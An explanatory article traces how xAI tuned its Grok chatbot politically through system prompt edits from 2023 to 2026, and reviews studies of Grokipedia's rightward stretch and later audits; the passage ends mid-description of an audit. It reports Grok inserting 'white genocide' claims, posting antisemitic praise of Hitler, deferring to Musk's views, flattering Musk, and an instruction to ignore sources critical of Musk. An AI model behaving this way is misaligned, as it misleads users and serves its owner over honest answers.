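# Elon Musk's Grok and whether ideologically tuned chatbots divide the public

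## Grok's launch as an "anti-woke" chatbot and Musk's first corrections, 2023 to June 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, released the chatbot Grok in November 2023. People use it through a website and apps, or by tagging it in a post on Musk's social network X (formerly Twitter), where it replies in public. Musk has promoted Grok from the start as a truth-seeking alternative to "woke" rivals, chiefly OpenAI's ChatGPT. xAI has altered it repeatedly, sometimes soon after he complained about an answer. The company renamed itself SpaceXAI and then SpaceX Super Intelligence in 2026, but nearly everything written about Grok's early years calls it xAI.

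Grok is a prominent example of an ideologically tuned chatbot, one whose maker deliberately adjusts it to favour a political outlook or to stop disfavouring one. The research scientist David Rozado, who has measured the politics of chatbots since their early days, thinks such products could divide the public. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), he warned that people may "gravitate toward AI tools that reinforce their preexisting beliefs". He also warned that if nearly all chatbots lean the same way, the range of opinion in society may narrow, or people may split into those who trust AI and those who regard it as a tool of manipulation.

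The first outcome is usually called fragmentation, which means that groups with different politics grow further apart in their beliefs because they use different chatbots. This can happen only if four conditions all hold.

1. Chatbots answer disputed questions differently.
2. People choose among chatbots by their politics.
3. The answers move people's beliefs, or harden the ones they have.
4. The far larger use of general-purpose chatbots does not swamp the effect.

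Grok's first year and a half is relevant mostly to the first of these. Musk wanted a chatbot that answered differently from ChatGPT and marketed Grok as one, but for a long time its answers weren't clearly different.

### Where slant gets in

Slant here means a measured tendency to favour the left or the right, and it can only be interpreted alongside the test used to measure it. A chatbot's maker can introduce slant, or try to remove it, at four places.

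Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Developers decide what goes into the collection and how much weight each part gets. A researcher in AI accountability explained in the newspaper Dawn in July 2025 that OpenAI showed its GPT-3 model Wikipedia up to six times more than other datasets because it rated Wikipedia's quality higher. Changing the collection means training the model again, which is slow. xAI spent about four months developing the first Grok model. It is also a poor way to produce a particular answer, because developers can't easily predict how adding or removing a batch of web pages will change the opinions a model expresses on a topic such as abortion.

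Fine-tuning is later training on chosen examples, or on ratings that people or other AI systems give to the model's answers. It costs much less than the initial training and can shift the views a model expresses on many subjects at once. Rozado's report included two experimental models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, whose makers had fine-tuned them on politically skewed text. Both scored further from the centre than any commercial chatbot he tested. xAI instructed the human "AI tutors" who rate Grok's answers to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", according to a Business Insider investigation that the Dawn article describes. In the same documents, xAI said that Grok should not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias.

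Retrieval means that the model searches the web, or posts on X, while it composes a reply. An operator can favour or exclude particular sources immediately, without retraining the model, but the change affects only answers that depend on a search. Outsiders also have some influence, because a chatbot that reads X will pick up what people post there.

The operator can also change the system prompt, the written instructions placed before every conversation. Anyone with access can edit it in minutes. Even a precisely worded edit often has imprecise effects, because the same instructions precede every question. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) describes a New York Times test that gave successive versions of Grok an ideology survey. The test found that updates up to July 11, 2025 had pushed more than half of the answers to the right and about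 a third to the left.

In a March 2026 article in the Taipei Times, Marc Faddoul, director of the group AI Forensics, adds a fifth layer, the safety filters that block or rewrite requests and replies. Filters can serve political ends, as Chinese chatbots' silence on Tiananmen Square shows, but they play little part in Grok's early history.

### "TruthGPT" and the launch

Musk first described the project in an April 2023 Fox News interview with Tucker Carlson. He called it "TruthGPT", a "maximum truth-seeking AI" that would try to understand the universe, and argued that an AI with that aim would be less likely to destroy humanity (Fortune, 2023). He complained that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be politically correct, "which is another way of saying untruthful things" (SFist, *Elon Musk Goes on Tucker Carlson*, 2023), and said that training AI to deceive was the path to dystopia.

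Musk's argument is that teaching a chatbot to avoid giving offence sometimes means teaching it to state falsehoods, and that a system that has learned to do this becomes dangerous as it grows more powerful. The argument depends most on the link between avoiding offence and stating falsehoods, which is also its weakest step. Much of what divides left from right concerns values, and a chatbot can decline to take sides on abortion without lying. Where the dispute is about facts, a preference for offensive answers is no better a guide to the truth than a preference for polite ones. It also matters who judges what is true, and Zahn (2023), in *Elon Musk slams AI 'bias' and calls for 'TruthGPT'*, reported that experts questioned Musk's own neutrality.

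xAI announced the product on November 3, 2023, with a new name and a softer pitch. *Announcing Grok* (2023) described a chatbot with wit, a "rebellious streak", live information from X and a willingness to answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". It said AI tools should be useful to "people of all backgrounds and political views" and acknowledged that Grok could still produce false or contradictory information. xAI promised fewer refusals but did not commit to a conservative chatbot. Musk's own description was more provocative. He called Grok "based & loves sarcasm" on X, according to PYMNTS's *Musk Unveils 'Spicy' and 'Rebellious' AI Chatbot Grok*. "Based" is online slang, common on the right, for holding opinions without caring who objects.

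### Rozado's test, December 2023

Conservative users soon complained that Grok sounded as woke as its competitors. On December 8, 2023, Rozado posted Grok's results on the Political Compass, an online test of more than 60 questions that scores economic views from left to right and social views from authoritarian to libertarian. Business Insider's *Elon Musk vows to change his AI chatbot* (2023) reported that Grok came out left-leaning and libertarian, much like ChatGPT. Rozado's chart placed Grok somewhat further left than ChatGPT.

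Musk replied that the chart exaggerated the situation, "but we are taking immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral", Business Insider reported. He did not say what the action was. A reasonable guess is fine-tuning or a new system prompt, since either would have been quick.

Musk's criticism of the chart had some merit, because the Political Compass makes a model pick from set answers, which few users ever do, and the test's designers decide where the centre lies. Rozado has made both criticisms of such tests himself, but he still thought Grok clearly leaned left. Marginal Revolution's *What is the political orientation of GROK?* (2023) quotes him as writing that Grok's answers to political questions "tend to often be left of center".

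His later work supports him on that. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 conversational models, and most of them, including Grok, scored left of centre. The lean appeared in fine-tuned models but not in the underlying models that had only been pre-trained, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left*. That would make fine-tuning the most likely cause, though this isn't proven. Rozado cautions that models with only pre-training often answer incoherently, and that this noise may hide an existing lean. Three of the four methods in his January 2025 report did find a slight lean in such models.

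Those four methods compared the models' wording with that of Republicans and Democrats in Congress, classified their policy recommendations, scored their tone toward public figures, and added up their results on orientation tests. On the combined index, a Grok beta ranked as the second least biased of 20 chatbots, though it still leaned moderately left. A small Google model ranked first without having been advertised as a correction for bias, so a good rank is weak evidence of deliberate balancing. Rozado's later update, *New results of state of the art LLMs*, found Grok 3 nearer the centre than its rivals on the average of four tests. This sequence is consistent with Musk's promise to move Grok toward neutral but can't confirm that he kept it, because both the tests and the models changed, and xAI has since retired all of these versions.

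A chatbot that is left of centre on some subjects and mistaken in a rightward direction on others may still score as a moderate on average. Grok 3's answers on climate change were not moderate. Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reported that the scientist Andrew Dessler found it repeating "well trodden denier talking points", which earlier versions had not done.

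### February 2025: the search instruction

xAI released Grok 3 on February 17, 2025. Six days later users were circulating a line from its system prompt: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." The user whose post the Latin Times reproduced located it in the part of the prompt "that returns search results". It was therefore a system prompt edit that worked through retrieval, and a precise one. It told Grok to discard sources for reaching a particular conclusion, however reliable they were. While the line was in place, Grok declined to use such sources when users asked who spread misinformation.

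Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI and its head of engineering, confirmed the edit the same day. He blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and said the employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone. According to Fortune (2025), he also said that xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out and that Musk "was not involved at any point". The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) quotes him calling the change "obviously not in line with our values".

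The wording of the instruction is on record, and xAI admitted that it was real. Babuschkin is the only source for the claims that a single employee added it, that the employee meant well, and that Musk was not involved. Even if his account is right, one person could tell Grok which criticism of the company's owner to ignore, and nobody reviewed the edit before users did.

### May 2025: "white genocide"

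After the next edit, Grok spent several hours on May 14, 2025, answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, the conspiracy theory that white people there, especially farmers, are being targeted for extermination. When someone asked about a baseball player's salary, Grok discussed an anti-apartheid song. In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, the propaganda researcher Renée DiResta writes that Grok responded to a video of a kitten playing in a sink with a lecture on the same theme. Grok argued the case without much conviction, calling the claim "highly debated."

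xAI's statement came late the following day. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, it said, "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the response bot on X had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", in violation of company policy. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes the statement and observes that a system prompt edit is how one would change a chatbot very fast with no regard for side effects. That explains the absurdity. An instruction about South Africa that precedes every conversation will surface in conversations about baseball.

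This time xAI named no one, and its statement gave no motive. Some later accounts attribute the change to an employee, and the company's promise to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review also suggests this. Many people suspected Musk, who was born in South Africa and often posts about violence against white people there. A month earlier, Grok's public answers had contradicted him on this subject, and the Trump administration had just admitted a group of white South Africans as refugees. The evidence against Musk is all circumstantial. Grok's explanation, that its creators had instructed it to accept the claim as real, is weak evidence because chatbots readily generate false accounts of their instructions.

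A few days later Grok expressed doubt about the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reported that the company traced this reply to the same edit, but The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected.

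The lasting result was that xAI became somewhat more open. It promised a round-the-clock monitoring team and began publishing the system prompts for both the Grok chat assistant and the bot on X on GitHub, a code-sharing site. In the first published text, xAI told Grok to be "extremely skeptical", according to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. This put xAI ahead of most of the industry. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison from July 2025, lists Anthropic as the only other company that published its chat service's prompts, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed nothing.

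The repository has gaps, however. xAI updated it by hand, and the programmer Simon Willison noticed that when the company explained Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, it quoted an instruction that had never appeared in the published history. By April 2026 Willison was calling Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products, so it is unclear whether xAI still publishes Grok's. The published prompts are good evidence that Grok received the instructions in them, but much weaker evidence that it received no others.

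### June 2025: "parroting legacy media"

In mid-June 2025 a gunman killed former Minnesota House speaker Melissa Hortman and her husband, and wounded a state senator and his wife. Musk presented the attack as proof that "the far left is murderously violent". Grok told users who asked that evidence did not support his claim (Berkowitz, 2025, *Inside Elon Musk's Grok*).

On June 17, Musk disputed Grok's answer to a user who had asked about political violence since 2016. Grok had written, "Right-wing attacks account for most deadly incidents," citing Reuters and the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. It added that biased reporting might skew perceptions and that definitions of violence vary. Musk replied, "Major fail, as this is objectively false. Grok is parroting legacy media ..." The exchange appears in Gizmodo's *Elon Says He's Working to Fix Grok After AI Disagrees With Him*.

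Musk's post offered no competing figures, and his criticism of Grok's sources was only partly fair. Reuters is legacy media, but Hadas Gold pointed out in CNN's *Elon Musk isn't happy with his AI chatbot* that Grok had also cited government data, including from the Department of Homeland Security. Several studies support the claim that right-wing violence in the United States has been deadlier, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Whether it has also been more frequent depends a good deal on what one counts, as Grok had more or less said.

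On June 21, Musk proposed a much bigger fix than a prompt edit. He wanted the next version of Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and to retrain on the result. VentureBeat's *Musk's attempts to politicize his Grok AI are bad for users* reported his complaint that other AI models contained "far too much garbage". He also asked X users to send in "divisive facts" that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true".

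In 2023 Musk had blamed the way OpenAI trained ChatGPT to behave. Now he was blaming the text that models learn from, which is the slowest of the four places to change and, on Rozado's evidence, probably not where most of the lean comes from. The plan was also circular, because the editor of human knowledge would be a successor to the model that, in Musk's view, had just got a question of fact wrong. Somebody would first have to decide which of that model's judgements were errors.

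It isn't known whether xAI ever used the facts people sent in. Faddoul describes Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia Musk launched that October, as a source of training data for Grok, which would make it the closest thing to the rewritten corpus. The public record shows no change to the model in June. The next documented correction, in the first days of July, was another edit to the system prompt.

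## The July 2025 "MechaHitler" episode and what the adjustments changed

Musk announced on July 4, 2025, that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users would notice the difference. Over that holiday weekend, the company added two instructions to the published system prompt of the bot on X. The first was to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*), and the second was to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided Grok could substantiate them.

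The edit fit Musk's complaint in June about "legacy media" and went further than xAI's earlier wording. A prompt from two months earlier had only warned Grok against deferring automatically to mainstream authority or media, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, considered the new prompt more aggressive. Users soon reported right-leaning answers. In one, Grok said that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

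### Sixteen hours on July 7 and 8

xAI's later account begins at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, when an update to "upstream" code went live. Upstream code runs before the bot composes its reply, and this update added a set of retired instructions to the ones already in force.

On July 8, Grok posted a series of antisemitic remarks on X. The best known concerned a troll account with a Jewish surname that had mocked children who died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas. Grok linked such surnames to "anti-white" activism. When asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Adolf Hitler and then described the measures of the Holocaust as effective. It also adopted the name "MechaHitler", from a robotic Hitler in a 1992 video game.

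At about 6 p.m. Eastern time, Grok called its posts "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration". xAI halted the bot's text replies that evening, which fits the company's figure of 16 hours. Grok's explanation does not fit well with xAI's later statement that the underlying model was not at fault.

Musk first explained the episode on July 9, the day xAI released its next model, Grok 4. He wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". xAI apologized for "horrific behavior" on the night of July 11 to 12. EarlyGame's *xAi's "MechaHitler"* reported that the bot's targets had included Poland's prime minister. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that a planned partnership between xAI and the US government collapsed after the episode.

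### Competing explanations

Musk's claim that users manipulated Grok is only partly right. The question about historical figures was a leading one, and many people on X enjoy making chatbots misbehave. But they had been trying since 2023, and manipulation can't explain why they succeeded to such a degree on one Tuesday in July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of Grok's Nazi references came without any prompting. The historian Angus Johnston also disputed the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*.

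In its apology, xAI blamed the retired instructions. It said it had run ablations, removing parts of the prompt to see which ones mattered, and had found three lines responsible. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging". xAI said these lines together led Grok to reinforce whatever leanings a thread already had, including hate speech, and to set aside its core values to make its replies engaging.

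This explains the timing far better than Musk's version does. But it doesn't make clear where the lines came from, and outsiders could not check it against the published prompts, which lacked the line about offending people. According to a New York Times report quoted in Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025), the old instructions also told Grok to be "maximally based". If xAI had once used all these instructions on the public bot, it is odd that nothing comparable happened then. One guess is that the old lines caused harm only when combined with the new ones from the July 4 weekend.

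xAI partly attributes Grok's replies to imitation of X posts, which explains their content better than their timing. Grok repeated a catchphrase from an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames. It is more likely to have learned the phrase from people than from any instruction, and it may have learned it before that day. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that xAI had trained Grok partly on X posts. That would help explain Grok's bigoted replies in threads that contained no bigotry to copy.

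None of this explains why the model's behaviour was so easy to change. The programmer Ian Bicking objected that a system prompt tweak can't push other models into Nazism. His claim is probably too strong, since users have talked many chatbots into saying terrible things, but the lines xAI blamed were mild by comparison. In *14 posts tagged "grok"*, Willison thought that even if the prompt caused the behaviour, this pointed to a looser approach to safety at xAI than at its competitors.

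Critics attributed the accident to a deliberate change of direction. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* traced the episode to Musk's efforts to build his politics into the model. This accounts for the rightward answers that users had already noticed, and for the resemblance between the line about political correctness that xAI had retired and the one it had just published. Musk came close to conceding the point on July 12, when he wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a "woke" Grok and "mechahitler". He was replying to a user who complained that Grok accepted claims that humans are changing the climate, that the police officer Derek Chauvin killed George Floyd, and that the extreme right commits more political violence than the left.

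Mike Masnick concluded in the Techdirt piece that Musk regards factual accuracy as "woke" and is knowingly steering Grok away from it. The post doesn't show this, because Musk may have thought the answers were wrong. Wanting a more conservative chatbot also doesn't explain the praise of Hitler, which xAI shut down the same day. The most plausible reading combines the accounts. xAI wanted Grok to move right and wrote instructions about its attitude to get it there. Those instructions, some restored by mistake, made the bot copy the worst content on X, and its training was too weak to prevent this.

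### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

Within two days of Grok 4's release, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before giving its own. Willison (2025) reports in *Grok* that he reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked Grok whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. Its reasoning log showed that it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, commenting that his stance "could provide context, given his influence". It then answered "Israel". For another user, Grok searched for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine".

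The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes the same behaviour on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but not on a question about the best type of mango. Grok searched more widely and produced a table of arguments for each side when Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported.

Masnick called the searches deliberate deception, citing a security researcher who had seen Grok try to hide them. Willison thought they were probably unintended, and he had the better evidence. Grok readily recited its system prompt, which did not mention Musk's opinions. Willison guessed that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so it searched for Musk's opinion when someone asked for its own.

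xAI gave almost the same account on July 15. Asked what it thinks, the company said, the model reasons that an AI has no opinions, and then searches for what xAI or Musk might have said so as to align itself with the company. A related fault concerned its surname. Grok 4 has none, so it searched the web, found the viral meme and answered "MechaHitler". xAI added an instruction that responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A second instruction told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity. Two days earlier xAI had promised a fix to the underlying model as well, writing that deference to its developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI".

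If xAI's account is right, a chatbot's answers can reflect its owner's politics without anyone writing them in. The model only has to be able to identify its owner and search for what he has said.

The instruction about Musk's opinions did not cover Grok's opinion of Musk himself. In November 2025, around the time xAI released Grok 4.1, the novelist Joyce Carol Oates mocked Musk on X, and users began asking Grok how he compared with other people. *Grok is an Epistemic Weapon* (Kirschenbaum, 2026) recounts that Grok judged him a better role model than Jesus and predicted that he would beat the boxer Mike Tyson "through grit and ingenuity". Other replies called him the world's top human.

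Musk said users had tricked Grok into exaggerating. People were certainly trying to get absurd answers, but asking who is the better role model is not a trick. Many observers suspected instead that training on feedback had made Grok sycophantic. That does not fully explain the answers either, because a sycophantic chatbot ordinarily flatters the person it is talking to, and the people asking were not Musk.

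### A week of edits, July 8 to 15

xAI kept changing the prompt. Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, summarizing a New York Times analysis, reports that xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line from the X bot after the antisemitic posts, and that Grok's answers moved sharply to the left. On July 10 a user asked about the biggest threat to Western civilization, and Grok named polarization fuelled by misinformation and disinformation. Musk apologized for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it by morning, according to Latin Times' *Musk rails against own idiotic AI chatbot*. The new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's regular themes.

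On July 8 Grok said that the number of genders was "potentially infinite". On July 11 xAI added instructions telling Grok to be more independent and not to blindly trust "secondary sources like the mainstream media". The same day, Grok dismissed the idea of infinite genders as "subjective fluff" and said there were two, The Decoder reported.

By July 15 xAI had restored a prompt line that allowed "politically incorrect" answers. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found the line in the prompts xAI published with the mid-July fix, while BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reported that the fix had removed it. The most likely reason for the conflict is that xAI keeps separate prompts for separate products. Willison had seen the line in the Grok 4 assistant's prompt on July 11, after it had been removed from the X bot's.

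### The New York Times analysis

In September 2025 the New York Times published an analysis of how these edits had changed Grok's answers. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago. They used Grok's API, the interface for programmers, which let them supply the system prompts xAI had used at different dates. They could then compare thousands of answers given under the May and July prompts.

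By July 11, more than half of Grok's answers had moved right, mostly on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times passage that FlowingData quotes. The gap between Grok's answers on economic and social questions therefore widened.

xAI could change Grok's answer to a disputed factual question by changing its prompt, without retraining the model. The question behind Musk's "parroting legacy media" complaint was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to answer it, saying it lacked neutral statistics. With the July 6 prompt, it answered that data and analysis associated the left with more violent incidents.

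The fertility answer is weaker evidence, although it looks like an even more exact correction. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) presents it as part of the shift the Times tracked. Grok can give opposite answers to the same question on the same day, as it did on Israel, so one reply before an edit and one after don't establish much.

The answers that moved left show how imprecise the method is. Probably no one at xAI wanted Grok to become more progressive on abortion. The shift may have happened because an instruction to distrust the media and think independently doesn't specify a conclusion. On topics where Grok's training already inclined it to the left, the instruction may have brought that inclination out. eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) reports that Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer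 scientist at Arizona State University, told the Times that such a system is "not that easy to control". He noted that Grok still criticized Musk and his positions every day.

Musk wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", and he promised that the next foundation model would be much better (Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces the post). The Times also tested the version that xAI sells to businesses without the public bot's instructions. The Decoder describes its answers as much more neutral and similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The public bot's rightward slant therefore came largely from xAI's instructions. But ChatGPT leans left on Rozado's tests, so Musk had some reason to think that the lean he disliked came from the foundation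 model rather than the prompt.

Replaying a prompt through the API isolates the effect of the instructions but leaves out the surrounding thread on X, which mattered a great deal on July 8. The Times's results show that xAI could make the public Grok answer some political questions differently from the underlying model. But because the Times mainly compared Grok with earlier versions of itself, the results don't show how far Grok stood from its rivals after July 2025, which researchers measured directly in the 2026 audits.

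## What Grokipedia and Grok say compared with their rivals, October 2025 to November 2026

Since late 2025 researchers have compared Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Grok writes, with Wikipedia, and Grok's answers to political questions with those of ChatGPT and other chatbots. The findings on Grokipedia mostly agree with each other, but the findings on Grok's answers don't.

### Grokipedia and its frozen edits

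Musk praised Wikipedia on its twentieth anniversary in 2021. A year later he said it was "losing its objectivity", and by December 2024 he was urging people to stop donating to it. He said Wikipedia repeats the propaganda of the "legacy media", much the same complaint he made about Grok's sources in June 2025. In September 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, suggested that xAI publish Grok's knowledge as an encyclopedia. Musk adopted the idea, then delayed the launch "to do more work to purge out the propaganda", according to Engadget's *X's Grokipedia is online after it briefly crashed out*.

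xAI opened the site on October 27, 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it had 885,279 articles the next day, against more than 7 million in English Wikipedia, which Musk likes to call "Wokipedia". Many of the articles weren't new. Some were nearly identical to Wikipedia's, with a small note acknowledging the source and its licence. Musk said this was intentional, because xAI had told Grok to take Wikipedia's top million articles and change their content. Grok wrote other articles from scratch, using material from across the web. Grokipedia is therefore partly an edited Wikipedia.

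Readers can't edit Grokipedia's articles, but they can highlight a passage and submit a correction through a form. Grok then approves or rejects it. In the first months, the median decision took about three minutes. Grok was soon submitting most of the suggestions it reviewed, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026).

In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) examined 225,496 suggested edits on about 34,500 pages and found essentially no decisions after April 25. To test whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, they submitted an indisputable fact, that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. It stayed in the queue alongside the same suggestion from other users. The articles had stopped changing too. The text was the same on all of the roughly 480 pages with archived copies from both before and after April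 24. By August some 13,000 suggestions were waiting. Grok started processing them again in September, around when CHIP Online published *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026), a Turkish report on the site's revival.

Grokipedia's audience is modest, at an estimated 6.7 million visits in June 2026, but other AI systems also cite it. DiResta and Robertson cite a count by the marketing software company Ahrefs of roughly 356,000 Grokipedia citations in AI answers, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million for Wikipedia. Ahrefs published its count in March, before the freeze, so it doesn't cover citations of outdated articles over the summer. Chatbots probably kept citing Grokipedia then, since xAI had not announced that anything was wrong.

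These citations complicate the argument that ideologically tuned chatbots divide the public. A ChatGPT user can get Grokipedia's version of a subject without choosing one of Musk's products. If Grokipedia has a slant, the citations spread that slant further, but they also make ChatGPT's answers more like Grok's.

### How far Grokipedia departs from Wikipedia

Reporters soon found extreme entries in Grokipedia. The Atlantic noted one that treated "white genocide" as ongoing, and the Guardian found flattering accounts of white nationalists and Holocaust deniers. The reporters went looking for such material, so their examples show that xAI was willing to publish it but not how common it is.

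Researchers have since compared Grokipedia with Wikipedia more systematically. Triedman and Mantzarlis's *What did Elon change?* (2025) covered 883,858 articles, 99.8% of Grokipedia at launch. They found 42 citations of the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront, although sources of very low credibility made up a small share of citations. Mohammadi and Yasseri, in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (2026), found that many Grokipedia articles closely resembled Wikipedia's, but that a considerable subset diverged and cited news outlets that leaned further right. Eibl and colleagues (2026) compared how the two sites frame controversial topics, and Vlahos and colleagues (2026) used a language model to audit the sites' political neutrality. Koch and Posztos's *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) summarizes this early research as finding that Grokipedia is longer than Wikipedia,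 framed further to the right and less neutral on politicians.

Koch and Posztos considered three possible explanations: Grokipedia might favour one party, exaggerate each politician's ideology, or reflect Musk's own political interests. To distinguish between them, they compared both sites' biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians, from Andrew Jackson to the current Congress. They collected 1,162 pairs in February 2026 and the full set on November 8, five days after the midterm elections.

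For each sentence in the biographies, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) estimated the probability that the writer supports conservatives and, separately, the probability that the writer supports liberals. Koch and Posztos define a biography's lean as its average conservative probability minus its average liberal probability. The shift is Grokipedia's lean minus Wikipedia's, so it is positive when Grokipedia is further right.

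Their example is Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, who signed an abortion ban known as the "Heartbeat Bill" in 2019. Wikipedia states that he signed it, and Grokipedia adds that he is "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier put the probability of a conservative author at almost zero for Wikipedia's sentence and almost one for Grokipedia's.

In February, 89% of the Republican biographies were further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, by 0.126 on average. The Democratic ones split almost evenly, with an average shift of 0.001. The average was 0.002 across all 98,013 biographies that the researchers could match, most of which aren't about American politicians, so Grokipedia doesn't tilt everything to the right. The November results were almost identical, even though xAI appears to have rewritten much of the site in March.

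Koch and Posztos found a pattern that the Democratic average doesn't show when they brought in the politicians' voting records. Political scientists use a score called DW-NOMINATE to place members of Congress on a scale from about −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), based only on their votes. For the 1,022 politicians with a score, lean rose with conservatism on both sites, but the slope was 0.437 on Grokipedia and 0.210 on Wikipedia. The same difference in voting therefore corresponds to about twice as large a difference in lean between Grokipedia biographies as between Wikipedia ones.

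The difference between the two sites follows a straight line:

shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × score

For a Democrat with a score of −0.4, this gives 0.067 − 0.091, or about −0.02, a very small move to the left. For a Republican at +0.5, it gives 0.067 + 0.114, or about +0.18, a move to the right. The shift is zero at a score of about −0.3, so Grokipedia tends to move the more liberal Democrats left and the moderate ones right, and these shifts cancel out.

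Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum and does not favour a party. The slopes support the stretching, but the constant in the equation means that the stretch is mostly on the right in practice. A politician exactly in the centre moves 0.067 to the right. Even a Democrat at the far end of the scale, with a score of −1, would move left by only 0.16, which is less than the Republican at +0.5 moves right.

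A defender of Musk could reply that Wikipedia, the basis of comparison, leans left, so correcting it should produce a shift to the right. That could explain the constant, but it explains the steeper slope less well, because removing a uniform tilt would move every biography by the same amount.

Musk's political spending made no measurable difference to how far Republicans' biographies shifted. His political action committee, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000 in the races of 27 of the Republicans, and their biographies shifted by 0.172. The shift was 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. The gap of 0.016 is well within the margin of error, but with so few politicians, the test can only rule out an additional shift of more than about 0.07, or half the shift that other Republicans receive. The test also does not measure how Grokipedia treats Musk himself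 or the causes he posts about.

The study's main weakness is its classifier, which can't reliably distinguish a sentence that takes a politician's side from one that describes the politician's positions. A biography with more detail about a conservative's views may therefore score as more conservative. Article length alone doesn't explain the result, because the ratio between the slopes stayed near two in the third of pairs whose articles were closest in length. The study is also limited because 592 of the politicians never served in Congress or otherwise lack a score.

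Koch and Posztos also can't say whether another company's model would have written the biographies the same way. They suggest that Grok may write about each politician as that politician's supporters would. If other models do this too, the stretching comes from having a language model write the encyclopedia, and xAI's politics may have little to do with it.

### Two audits of Grok with opposite results

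In June 2026 the Washington Post asked the models behind six chatbots about contentious political issues and sorted their short answers by whether they gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90%, according to Digital Trends. Grok 4.3 gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones.

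Arya, the chatbot of the conservative social network Gab, also leaned left on the test. It belongs to a small group of products that are more openly partisan than Grok. Brookings describes Gab AI and Truth Search as the work of conservative social media companies that wanted to counter the liberal bias of mainstream chatbots. Arya's result suggests that advertising a chatbot as conservative doesn't guarantee conservative answers. One possible reason is that small companies usually build on models that others have trained and add their politics afterwards.

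Four months later, a research group called Convovo seemed to reach the opposite conclusion about Grok. On October 21, it asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. It gave the models only the name of the race, let them search the web, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. It asked about each race three times, for a total of 1,437 answers per model.

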